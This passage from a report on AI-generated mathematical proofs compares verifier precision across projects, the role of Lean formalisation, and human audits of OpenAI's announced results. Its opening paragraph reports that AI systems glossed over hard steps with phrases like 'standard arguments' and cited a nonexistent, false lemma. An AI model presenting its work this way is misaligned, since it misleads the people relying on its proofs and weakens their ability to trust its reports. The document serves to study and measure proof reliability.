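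The failures resemble the false acceptances described earlier. The proofs tended to cover routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes with a phrase like "standard arguments". One system based its solution to a probability problem on a lemma it attributed to published work. The lemma doesn't seem to appear there, and the referees found a counterexample to it. Three of the systems had software around the model meant to check citations, but missing and incorrect references were still common.

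Researchers have since used the referee reports to test verifiers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 of the proofs, 13 of them flawed and 3 correct. These proofs match the intended use far better than exam questions do, but with three correct proofs, a verifier's TPR can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

*QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems in collaboration with mathematicians, reports the highest rate of expert agreement with a verifier's acceptances. The system's verifier, built on GPT-5.5, accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs from 18 research projects, and the experts agreed with all 17.

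| Project | Reviewed after a model or system approved them | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| UQ | Answers to 91 questions | 10 |
| Erdős problems, Aletheia | 200 | 63, of which 13 answered the intended question |
| QED | 17 | 17 |
| TCSAlgBench | 10 | 10 |

Approvals from newer systems are clearly more reliable than those from 2025, but the rows aren't directly comparable. The theorems in TCSAlgBench come from published papers, so a solver couldn't fail by trying to prove a false statement. In QED, experts worked with the system on problems from their own fields, which makes misreadings like those of the Erdős problems less likely. The samples are also small, so even for 17 correct proofs out of 17, the Wilson interval for precision extends down to 82%.

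All these figures measure precision, and none gives the TPR. QED's verifier rejected 197 candidates, some of which may have been correct. Missed correct proofs may not matter to someone who only wants publishable proofs, but they might matter to someone hoping to solve one particular problem.

### When a program checks the proof

A proof in Lean largely removes the need to trust a model's opinion of the reasoning. In January 2026, Harmonic's Aristotle system produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as the first Erdős problem recognised as solved autonomously by AI with no earlier solution found. The problem was minor, and Feng and colleagues note that the argument seems to be inspired by earlier human work.

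On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten harder results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which an internal model had proved and then formalised in Lean. They include a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which held that groups of a certain kind can be recovered from an algebra built out of them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) then gave five models 68 open Erdős problems, chosen because a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a good journal. Each problem had a budget of $300, and only formally verified solutions counted. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. With Lean as the strong check, an expert doesn't have to read the failed attempts to find out that they are wrong.

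Lean checks only the statement someone has written in its language. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that people still have to confirm that this statement means the same as the published theorem, and that the result is as new as its announcement suggests. A statement that matches its source can still fail to express the intended problem. Aletheia correctly solved Erdős problem 75 as the database gave it, and the database had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős's wording didn't express the problem he had in mind.

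The audit covered 18 assessments of OpenAI's ten results and found no confirmed error in any main result. One reviewer wanted major revisions to a chapter whose written argument was too compressed to check independently. Reviewers also mistakenly reported an error because the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. Their objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and they withdrew it after seeing the original. A language model that receives extracted text could make the same mistake, so it is safer to give a verifier the source file.

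A model working in Lean also has fewer known results to build on, because little of the research literature has been formalized in it.

Writing the Lean statement can itself be difficult. Yang and colleagues tried to produce Lean versions of the 398 theorems in TCSAlgBench and kept 221 that compiled and passed automated checks. In one check, a model translated each Lean statement back into ordinary language without seeing the original theorem, and two other models had to agree that the translation was consistent with the theorem. UQ's cycle-consistency prompt is similar but starts from an answer instead of a Lean statement. Yang and colleagues call the 221 statements provisional because Lean can't catch the error if a weak verifier accepts a mistranslated theorem.
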